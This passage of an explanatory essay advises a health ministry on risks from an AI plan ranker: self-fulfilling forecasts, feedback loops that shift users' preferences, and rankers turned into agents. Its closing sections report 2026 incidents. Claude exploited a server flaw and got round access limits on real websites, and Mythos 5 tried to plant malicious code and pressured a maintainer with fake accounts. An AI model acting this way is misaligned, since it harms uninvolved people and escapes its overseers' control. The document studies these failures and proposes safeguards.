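Exaggerated forecasts can have a lower error than honest ones. If the ministry forecasts a 90% chance of staying open for strong clinics and 10% for weak ones, the real chances become 80% and 20%. Every forecast is then wrong by ten points, but the average squared error falls from 0.179 to 0.170 because it is easier to tell which clinics will stay open. The model with the lowest average squared error makes these exaggerated forecasts. Compared with honest forecasts, they cause about one more weak clinic in thirty to close and one more strong clinic in thirty to survive.

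Squared error is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means forecasters who can't affect the outcome get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that when forecasts affect outcomes, every such rule has cases where the best-scoring forecast is not honest, even though exactly one honest forecast exists.

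The plan ranker would face a similar incentive if the ministry rewarded it for accurate forecasts. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers an expert who predicts the result of each available action for someone who then chooses one. The expert gains by steering that person towards the action with the most predictable result. Likewise, the ranker's forecast would be more accurate if the ministry chose a plan that reliably averts 300 deaths than if it chose one that averts somewhere between 500 and 3,000. Hudson removes this incentive by making several experts compete.

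Retraining can avoid this problem, because it compares models on data that already exist and doesn't reward them for making the next data easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it settles on a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In the clinic example, if each one-point change in a forecast moved the real chance by more than a point, retraining would push the forecasts for strong clinics up to 100%.

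Stable forecasts can also be bad for people. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers look for methods that produce models that work well on the data those models bring about. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them, but warns that such predictions are often undesirable. Suppose the ministry sends each district as many doses of vaccine as a model expects it to use. If the model predicts 1,000 doses and 1,200 people want the vaccine, the district uses exactly 1,000, so the forecast is perfect even though 200 people who want the vaccine don't get it.

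### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski's short story *The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic* is about this problem. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises it as the story of a forecasting system that is supposed to be as accurate as possible and ends up interfering with the world. If it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise, and many people vote according to its predictions. One character worries that the system might favour permanent misery because unchanging misery is easy to predict.

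*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* raises the same worry without a fictional example. A powerful system that improved its score by making the world more predictable would be dangerous, because people are more likely to be dead or controlled by an AI in the most predictable worlds.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that a predictor would look for self-fulfilling forecasts by default. A forecast isn't available to the predictor while it is still being worked out, and the predictor may have no special awareness of itself, treating the machine that makes the forecasts as one more object in the world. A commenter argued that training would favour models whose predictions come true. Maxwell's reply, summed up as "Selection, not control", was that gradient descent looks for settings that minimise an error on given data.

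Maxwell and the commenter had different training methods in mind. Maxwell was thinking of a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, which the model's predictions can't affect. The commenter was thinking of a model that predicts the future and learns from what happens next. In that case, a prediction that brings itself about gets a good score, and training reinforces it. Maxwell accepted that this was possible, but considered it closer to reinforcement learning and not the design under discussion. The commenter replied that engineers could train a model this way and still believe they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

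I think that reply would be the important one for the ministry, because nobody has to decide to build such a loop.

 The ministry's engineers could create one just by retraining the ranker each year on whatever happened after its last list.

Another commenter described a predictor that drifts even though it treats its forecasts as having no influence. Each day it forecasts either A or B, choosing at random in proportion to the probability it assigns to each. When it forecasts A, A happens 99% of the time. When it forecasts B, B always happens. If it forecasts A on half of all days, A happens on only 49.5% of all days, so it slightly lowers its estimate for A. In the long run it forecasts B every day, only because forecasting B makes B happen slightly more reliably than forecasting A makes A happen.

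Demski gave a more human example in the same discussion, in which someone often asks the predictor what they are going to do and tends to do what it says. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the predictor learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Demski thought that the pair were in effect optimising for a self-fulfilling prediction, although neither was looking for one. The same could happen to a committee that asks the ranker which plans its members are likely to adopt.

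### Incentives that a training method can hide or reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests which training methods exploit loops like these. The paper calls a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data *auto-induced distributional shift*. Such a change can be good. When a collision alarm works well, drivers brake and the collision it predicted doesn't happen.

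In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. A recommender trained on today's clicks has an incentive to change its readers' tastes, but the incentive stays hidden as long as training never links today's list to tomorrow's clicks.

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a point in the next round, much as list B loses a click today and gains three tomorrow. The learning rule counts only the current round, so the agent should never learn to cooperate. In the other test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than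 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict.

With ordinary training, the learners passed both tests, and the incentives almost always stayed hidden. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs several copies of a learner side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth, then varies their settings. With large populations, the learners often failed the tests, even though the score had not changed and each copy still learned only from the current round.

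One reason is that the comparison between copies covers a longer period than the learning rule does, as it did when the engineers added up two days of clicks. To check this, the team replaced population-based training with another outer method that could add up rewards over several rounds. This method also produced cooperation, but only when it added up rewards over more than one round.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it compared the copies after every round. The clicks example suggests why. The version that showed list B on the first day has a reader with a new taste on the second, so it gets 9 clicks that day while the other version gets 6. Engineers who looked only at the second day's clicks would still keep B. Q-learning, a standard method, had a similar problem without comparing copies. Its agent usually repeated its last action, so it tended to be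 cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated earlier. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

These results mean the ministry can't rule out a feedback loop by checking that the ranker's score covers only the current year. Suppose ten regions each use a different version of the ranker, and after a year the ministry adopts the version whose plans the regional committees approved most often. The officials would be doing population-based training by hand, and they might select the version that had changed its committee's tastes the most.

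Krueger and colleagues tried to fix the problem with *context swapping*, which repeatedly moves the learners between copies of the environment. In the clicks example, after list B changed a reader's taste, the version that shows list A would get that reader, so B would gain no advantage. Context swapping nearly eliminated the behaviour in both tests, although cooperation stayed as high as 20% in one set-up with ten learners.

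Context swapping did not work in their simulation of a news recommender. Showing an article always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Some change was therefore certain, and the researchers tested whether selection between versions of the recommender would add to it. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, typically until only one type was left. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak learners can't exploit the incentive. The researchers built the effects on readers into the simulation, so its results are evidence about training methods, not about how easily real readers change.

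### Simulated users whose tastes can shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how much such changes could harm users. Their simulated users gradually moved towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more consistently, which made them easier to please.

The team trained one recommender for immediate engagement and another, by reinforcement learning, for total engagement over time. They then valued users' choices by the tastes users had at that moment, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They trained a third recommender on all three measures at once.

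| Trained for | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term value on all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement scored best on the measure that companies normally use, but its users' choices were worth nothing when judged by their original tastes. The recommender trained for immediate engagement shifted tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. Removing the long-term incentive, as several designs do, therefore reduces the shift but may not stop it.

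Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change tastes, and that real settings may differ. The table shows that the effect is possible, but not how common it is.

Their method of predicting the shift may be more useful to a ministry. They trained a model on records of past recommendations and choices, then used it to estimate how tastes would change under a recommender that nobody had yet used. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the harmful one. In one comparison, its estimated total on the three measures was 7.17, while the true total was 3.36.

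None of the three measures distinguishes manipulation from learning. If the committee comes to prefer cheap preventive programmes because it has learned some epidemiology, its original preferences are a poor standard for judging the ranker.

### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The results were published in 2023. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change greatly altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

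Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching off a feed algorithm might not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. This switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others, so the team could compare each group with users whose feed setting stayed the same. The figures below are in standard deviations, and positive figures for the three political attitudes mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin position.

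| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

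These effects are small but not trivial. For example, the share of people with a negative view of Ukraine's president was 7.4 percentage points higher among those who switched the algorithm on. The algorithm made no measurable difference to which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

The accounts that people followed help to explain why switching the algorithm off did nothing. Users who switched it on became more likely, by 0.18 standard deviations, to follow conservative political activists. The researchers also found that posts by conservative accounts would have made up 9 percentage points more of these users' chronological feeds than of the comparison group's. The algorithm had changed the pool of posts from which later feeds would draw, and users who switched it off kept following the same accounts. This could also explain the null result at Meta, where the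 participants had been using the algorithm before the experiment began.

That explanation is plausible but not certain. Only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to choose for themselves, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. X's algorithm also adds posts from accounts that people don't follow, so the experiment tested more than the effect of reordering a fixed list.

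*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) came closer to testing order alone. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people used X with a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. They had three days of normal use, followed by a seven-day treatment period. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra ones near the posts some participants were reading. The rest saw their normal feeds.

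People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0 to 100 scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. But both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be very small. Anger changed by about 5 points out of 100 while people used the feed, but there was no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

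This study found an effect on hostility between parties, while Gauthier and colleagues found none, but the treatments were very different. Moving hostile posts down the feed cut people's exposure to them by 91% and was a far more targeted change than switching people between X's two feeds.

Neither experiment shows that a ranker aimed to change anyone. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, the researchers chose the new order themselves. They found no significant effect on how long people stayed on X or how often they visited, reposted or liked posts. So the study showed no sign of the second link in the loop, in which changed people produce a higher score, though a larger study might find a small effect.

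In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, engagement rose, and posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. X's algorithm may have promoted conservative activists because their posts were popular, or because of choices its owner made. X's engineers may also have kept versions of the algorithm that had changed users in profitable ways. Someone who can only switch the algorithmic feed on and off could not tell these explanations apart.

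### Looking for the loop in a plan ranker

The ministry can start with the training data and mark every record that an earlier ranking or decision could have affected. Krueger and colleagues mention a medical example of what can go wrong without this check. A model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk than other patients. Their risk was lower because doctors had been treating them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the prediction to give them less care would have put them in danger. Similarly, a plan ranker might recommend closing expensive programmes because few people die of the disease in the districts that have them.

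Next, the ministry should find out who chooses between versions of the ranker, and on what evidence. It should include the supplier, which may test several versions on other customers and sell the one those customers liked best. A supplier can select a version that influences people this way, even if it truthfully says that no version was trained to do so.

To measure the influence directly, the ministry could introduce the ranker in half of its regions, chosen at random. After a year, committees in every region would rate the same set of plans, written by people who had never seen the ranker's lists. A difference in ratings between the two halves would show that the ranker had changed the committees' tastes. The ministry has to run this test when it first introduces the ranker, because the results from X suggest that taking a ranker away later may reveal nothing.

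A second comparison could show whether training had selected for that influence. Engineers would train one copy of the ranker on data from regions that used it and another on data from regions that did not, then give each copy to committees that had never used the ranker. If the first copy changed its committees more, the feedback would be a likely cause.

Both tests need more people than most ministries have. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, about the size of the overall shift in attitudes on X, the ministry would need roughly 1,100 people in each group. With 100 committee members in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. A null result from so few people would not be very reassuring, so the ministry should also, where it can, prevent a version from being chosen because it changed the committee's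 tastes. It could do this by choosing between versions using the outside epidemiologists' estimates instead of the committee's ratings.

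## Step six: ask how easily the ranker becomes an agent

A plan ranker that passes every check so far can still become something those checks did not cover. Someone can build a loop in which a program carries out the ranker's top suggestion, reports the result and requests the next one. Training may also give the ranker aims about the world before anyone connects it to anything. The ministry can prevent the loop by controlling who may connect the ranker to other systems, but this would not detect aims that came from training.

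### The loop

Yudkowsky's single line of shell command was only a slight exaggeration, because the whole loop fits into six lines:

```
history = [latest report on the disease]
repeat until someone stops the program:
    options = propose(history)
    best    = top(rank(options, history))
    result  = carry_out(best)
    history = history + [result]
```

The plan ranker already proposes and ranks options, so to turn it into an agent, programmers only have to add a way to carry out the best option and a record of what happened. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, describes the same program and concludes that better planning tools will make better agents.

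The loop makes the system persistent. If a supplier refuses an order, a printed plan fails, while the loop records the refusal and searches for another way to get the vaccine. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of working. The whole plan then works only 36% of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). If the loop detects each failure and retries the step once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 98% without any improvement in the ranker.

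Effects and selection also build up from one round to the next. Refrigerators ordered in the first week make a larger vaccine order possible in the second. Picking the best of 1,000 options takes about 10 bits of selection, so twenty rounds can add up to 200 bits, compared with 20 bits for picking one plan out of a million.

The loop does not change the score. If the ranker ignores deaths from other diseases, it will keep ignoring them unless the history includes those deaths and the score counts them. A ranker that only checks whether budgets add up would not become dangerous in a loop, because it would just keep producing budgets that add up. The loop makes a bigger difference when the score is a forecast. Even Ngo's planner for hypothetical situations would become an agent in the real situation, because the loop gives it a description of that situation every round and acts on its answer.

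People can carry out the best option instead of software. If officials ask the ranker every Monday what to do next, do it, and type in the results on Friday, they have built the same loop with people in it. It runs more slowly, and any official can refuse. The ministry can check whether this is a real safeguard by counting how often officials carry out the top suggestion unchanged. If they do so 99 times out of 100, and the one exception was a clerical mistake rather than a refusal, the ministry effectively already has an agent.

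### Why organisations remove the person

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will give up systems that only advise, because agents are worth more money and are more intelligent.

The argument about money starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person takes up a share h of the time each decision needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. In Branwen's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system, so the system can run at most twice as fast as it does now. Trading firms can't afford that limit, and when their software goes wrong, losses can mount before anyone works out what to stop.

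This applies to some of a ministry's decisions more than others. Suppose the ranker allocates each day's vaccine in one minute and an official reviews the allocation for thirty. A faster ranker would save at most 3% of the time, while dropping the official would make the process 31 times as fast. For a five-year programme, a committee that deliberates for two weeks adds less than 1% to the total time. The ministry should therefore expect strong pressure to drop the officials who review daily allocations, but little to drop the committee that chooses the programme.

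Branwen also thinks the person eventually makes the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among the program's suggestions, as the committee does with its shortlist. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that adding a person usually made results worse when the AI was better at the task. But a committee has more to gain than a chess player from overruling the machine, because it might prevent a disaster rather than just save a game.

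The short version of the argument about intelligence is that an agent can always choose not to act, so it can do anything a tool can do and sometimes more. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument also compares agents and tools only on task performance, so it doesn't count harm that the task's score leaves out.

A system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose the ministry can afford 100 surveys to estimate the total number of cases in two districts, and the standard deviation of the counts is nine times as large in one district as in the other. Splitting the surveys equally gives an estimate with variance 1/50 + 81/50 = 1.64. Putting 90 of them in the more variable district gives 1/10 + 81/90 = 1.0, which is 39% lower. A system that could move its surveys as results came in would find this split without knowing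 the variation beforehand.

This is a real advantage, but the ranker can get it without access to the ordering system, by recommending the next survey for an official to approve. Many of the actions on Branwen's list are even further from the outside world, such as choosing which part of an input to devote computation to or which examples to train on. Such cases show that choosing makes a system more intelligent, but not that the system must be free to act on the world.

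By 2026 developers had moved in the direction Branwen predicted. AISafety.info gives as early examples OpenAI's Operator, which clicks and types in a web browser, and a similar feature for Claude. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) observes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. Developers clearly find agents worth selling. But Branwen's claim that tools are an unstable arrangement depends on whether organisations that keep a person in charge are losing out to those that don't, and that is less clear.

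### Can training alone produce an agent?

A ranker could contain a learned optimiser, a search with an objective of its own, even if engineers trained it only to score plans. For example, a network trained on records of past disease programmes could learn rules of thumb, such as that mobile clinics do well in rural districts, but these will often fail on unfamiliar plans. A network that predicts what officials, patients and suppliers would do next could score such plans more accurately, so training may favour it. That network would contain a search for good courses of action in a described situation. It might also apply this search to its own situation, and choose its scores for the effect they will have.

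That last step is the doubtful one. When engineers train a network on old records, its scores can't change what happened, so skewing a score to influence somebody only increases its error. The network could score accurately throughout training and start skewing scores later, but training would not have rewarded that aim, so it would have to arise as a by-product of something else. This argument is much weaker for a ranker trained on what happened after it produced its own lists, for the reasons given in step five.

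So the danger depends on the kind of training. A commenter on Bengio and colleagues' *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) described a spectrum. At one end is a system that takes many actions per second for years and is trained on a company's share price, which would almost certainly make it a powerful agent. At the other end are systems whose training depends only on their outputs, not on what happens as a result. Today's language models lie in between, because developers reward them for outcomes, but on shorter tasks with less contact with the world. A plan ranker with a property score would be at the safe end, while one trained on the deaths recorded after it produced its lists would be much closer to the share-price system.

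The commenter allowed one exception, where engineers train a harmless-looking system to copy the outputs of a powerful agent. Another commenter pointed out that systems at the safe end may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra power may itself bring more agency. In an extreme case, engineers could pick a network's settings at random until they found some that worked. Nobody thinks the result would be safer, even though this method never rewards the network for anything.

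Chess provides the clearest evidence that training can put look-ahead into a ranker. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a search with a neural network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. On its own, the network is a ranker, since it takes in a position and gives each possible move a probability. In positions with a single best line of play, the researchers could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing that activity on the square of the future move made the network much worse at finding the right move for the current turn, which shows that it was using this information.

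The experiments show that a system can look ahead even when nobody programmed it to and its only output is a ranking of moves. The positions were chosen to require looking ahead, so the experiments don't show how often the network does this or how widely it compares alternatives.

Language models do something similar when they write. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, prepared possible rhyming words before it began the second line of a couplet. One such line ended in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that word inside the model, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

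In both cases, the objective concerns the network's immediate task. Leela's network looks for good moves for whichever side is to play, and it does nothing to get more games played or to choose its opponents. Claude was planning a line of verse. These cases are evidence for the first half of the worry, that training can produce something like planning inside a system that only scores or predicts, but not for the second half, that the planning comes to be about the world the system operates in.

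### When good performance requires a world model

Looking ahead requires some model of what follows from what. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that for certain tasks a system can't perform well without such a model.

The proof turns knowledge into bets. Suppose a system has to choose between two bets, L and R, with chances of success u_L and u_R, and it picks the worse one with probability w. Its *regret* is the share of the best possible chance of success that it gives up:

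regret = w × |u_L − u_R| / max(u_L, u_R)

If the bets succeed 80% and 20% of the time, the regret is 0.75 × w, where w is how often the system picks the worse bet. A system with a regret of 1.5% therefore picks the worse bet 2% of the time.

Nayebi's bets are about how often an action leads to a result. For example, an agent might send a mobile clinic to a village n times. Before it starts, it must bet on whether the clinic will reach its vaccination target at most k times or more than k times. An observer can pose this bet for every k from 0 to n. An agent that bets well will switch sides near the true rate, so if it switches at about 700 out of 1,000, the observer can infer that it expects success 70% of the time. By repeating this for every action and result, the observer can build a table of what the agent expects each action to lead to, and that table is a model of the agent's world.

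The theorem limits the average error in the table. For one choice of the constants in the proof, it is

average error ≤ 2/√n + (average regret)/0.75 + a term that shrinks like 1/n

With an average regret of 1.5% and n = 10,000, the first two terms come to 0.02 + 0.02, so the table is accurate to about four percentage points. With n = 1, the first term alone is 2. No probability can be wrong by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. Nayebi notes that an agent whose goals take only one step can do well without an accurate model.

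These results assume a small world that the agent can observe completely. Further theorems cover agents that see only part of their world. In these, the bet is a report that has no effect, but the agents still need a memory that separates situations with different futures. A ranker also only makes reports, so the same reasoning suggests that a ranker that reliably forecasts long plans well must have something like a world model, which the ministry can't remove without losing the forecasts.

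But a world model isn't a goal. Nayebi's agent receives its goals from outside, and the same table is equally useful whether the agent has bet on many successes or few. A model that predicts how an epidemic spreads would be as useful to someone who wanted to start one as to the ministry. To have a goal, a system would also need a way to favour some predictions over others and choose its outputs accordingly, and the theorems don't imply that it would acquire one.

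They do imply that the part a ranker lacks could be small. A ranker that can predict what officials will do after an order goes out already has much of the information it would need to manipulate them. Nayebi stresses that good performance requires only the information that the tasks test, so the ministry can limit this information by limiting the tasks. For example, a ranker that forecasts how infections spread needs a model of contacts between people, but not of how the finance minister responds to flattery.

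### A system built to stay on the ranking side

The best-known proposal to keep powerful AI from becoming an agent is *Scientist AI*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his team. The system would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and the other would answer questions by giving the probability that something is true or will happen. Both would track their own uncertainty.

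The training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution. The team contrasts this with evidence that today's systems become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. To stop the system from influencing what it predicts, users can ask about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect, as with the counterfactual oracle.

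The ministry could use such a system to forecast the results of each plan, or as a *guardrail* that estimates the probability that a proposed action will do harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit. The team also expects to use the same system to work out which experiment would teach scientists most. If that works, it answers part of Branwen's argument, because the system would get the benefit of choosing its data while people ran the experiments.

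In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea. The paper is a research plan, so it argues for the design's safety but reports no tests of a finished system. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of infinite computing power, and a real system would only approximate the best solution.

Bengio's team concedes that the design doesn't prevent someone from turning the system into an agent. A user could ask it what to do to achieve a goal, do it, feed in the observations and ask again. The team's paper leaves preventing this to technical guardrails, security and law.

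One commenter thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A network that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a player as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves", even though the network is unchanged, and Leela's network shows that the example is realistic. The commenter also expected a sufficiently powerful system to form hypotheses about itself, and thought it might find several models of the world that fit the data equally well and choose among them in ways nobody could monitor. An approximate system might have this freedom over its probabilities, though one that had reached the single best solution would not. The commenter added that imagining a world without the system stops helping if several systems collude. A second copy of the same system would be a poor guardrail against collusion.

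Another commenter went further, arguing that a system becomes an agent if people act on its advice at all. The most convincing reply was that a powerful agent selects its outputs to cause an outcome, even if people try to prevent it. If the readers changed how they planned to respond, the agent would have to change its output. An oracle that answers by what is true gives the same answer whatever its readers intend to do with it. (The reply set aside self-fulfilling predictions.)

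The ministry's engineers can therefore test the ranker by telling it that the committee will adopt its first plan, adopt its last plan, or ignore the list, and checking whether the forecasts change. A system that only reports what each plan would do if officials followed it should give the same forecasts each time. Someone then asked a harder question, whether a truthful oracle would still push the world in some direction if people used it in the most obvious way, for instance by copying its code straight into a robot. If they had asked it "which code makes the robot do the most?", it probably would, because the answer is the result of a search. A person who picks the highest forecast is also selecting, even if all the forecasts are honest.

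### What agents did on real websites

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show what changes when a model can carry out its own suggestions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude did on real websites during tests and the company's own work. Claude exploited a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, and submitted a sensitive form it should not have. It also got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

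None of these actions would have looked alarming on a list. A person who read "submit the form" there could have crossed it out, but Claude submitted the form before anyone judged whether it should. One would also expect the loop to get round restrictions, because it records a refusal in the history as one more failed step.

The second incident was more serious. UK AISI was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI found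 no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then studied the behaviour in simulations. The more information Mythos 5 had showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, the more often it said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking at the same rate, and continued in every run even with the most information. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack had a much larger effect, reducing this to 3 runs out of 25.

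Six of the seven models in this comparison, most clearly Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in only three models.

A larger set of simulated challenges showed how much models differ:

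| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | harmful or out of bounds |
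| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom never attacked, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw no workable way to attack, so it might do so where it was easier. The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is also hard to interpret, because they were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it received were fabricated, so its figure may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

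These incidents don't show that the models had aims of their own. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it complete the task. In a separate assessment of other incidents, Anthropic found that its models never pursued anything beyond their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop the task. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, which should give a health ministry some reassurance. But a strong push to finish the task, combined with a loop in which obstacles are treated as problems to solve, was enough to endanger strangers without any hidden goal.

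### Judging an action and taking it

The ministry's engineers might test a model as a ranker before letting it act, by giving it a hundred plans, some of them harmful, and checking that it puts the harmful ones at the bottom. Passing this test would not establish that the model would avoid those plans as an agent. The findings about Mythos 5 show that a model can judge an action correctly when someone asks about it and still take that action in the middle of a long task.

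One possible explanation is that alignment training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though Järviniemi and colleagues could not test this without knowing how Anthropic had trained the model. Part of the explanation may also be that a language model working as an agent doesn't have to rank its options. The six-line loop always takes the top-ranked action, so the ranking predicts what it does. A language model can go straight from the history to an action, and then its answer to a question about harm is a separate output that may have no influence on what it does.

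The ministry should therefore treat a connected ranker as a new system and test it again on the kind of task it will do, with simulated suppliers and officials. The earlier results for the ranker's scores and reviewers still apply to the ranker alone, but the ministry can't use them to predict what the agent will do in its fortieth round.

The gap also suggests a safeguard. If a model's judgements are better than its conduct, engineers can ask it whether each proposed action would harm anyone outside the programme, and stop the action if it says yes. In the simulations, this would probably have stopped many of the attacks. It would not have stopped all of them, because Mythos 5 needed about four additional pieces of information before its answers were right more often than wrong. Its answers about whether the maintainer was real also got worse as the task went on, and it supported the wrong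 ones with bad arguments. For example, it treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI.

It would be better to ask a separate model that has not worked on the task, and to show it the proposed action and the known facts but not the agent's reasons. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed one of the other incidents because the agent's reasoning made its actions look justified. Even a good reviewer can only stop actions that are held until it answers, so the ordering system should refuse any order that has not been reviewed.

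Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded to its October findings more simply, by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Branwen's economic argument suggests that a company is unlikely to do the same to a product that customers pay for because it acts. But a ministry that only wants ten good plans a year would lose little by running the ranker on a computer connected only to a printer.
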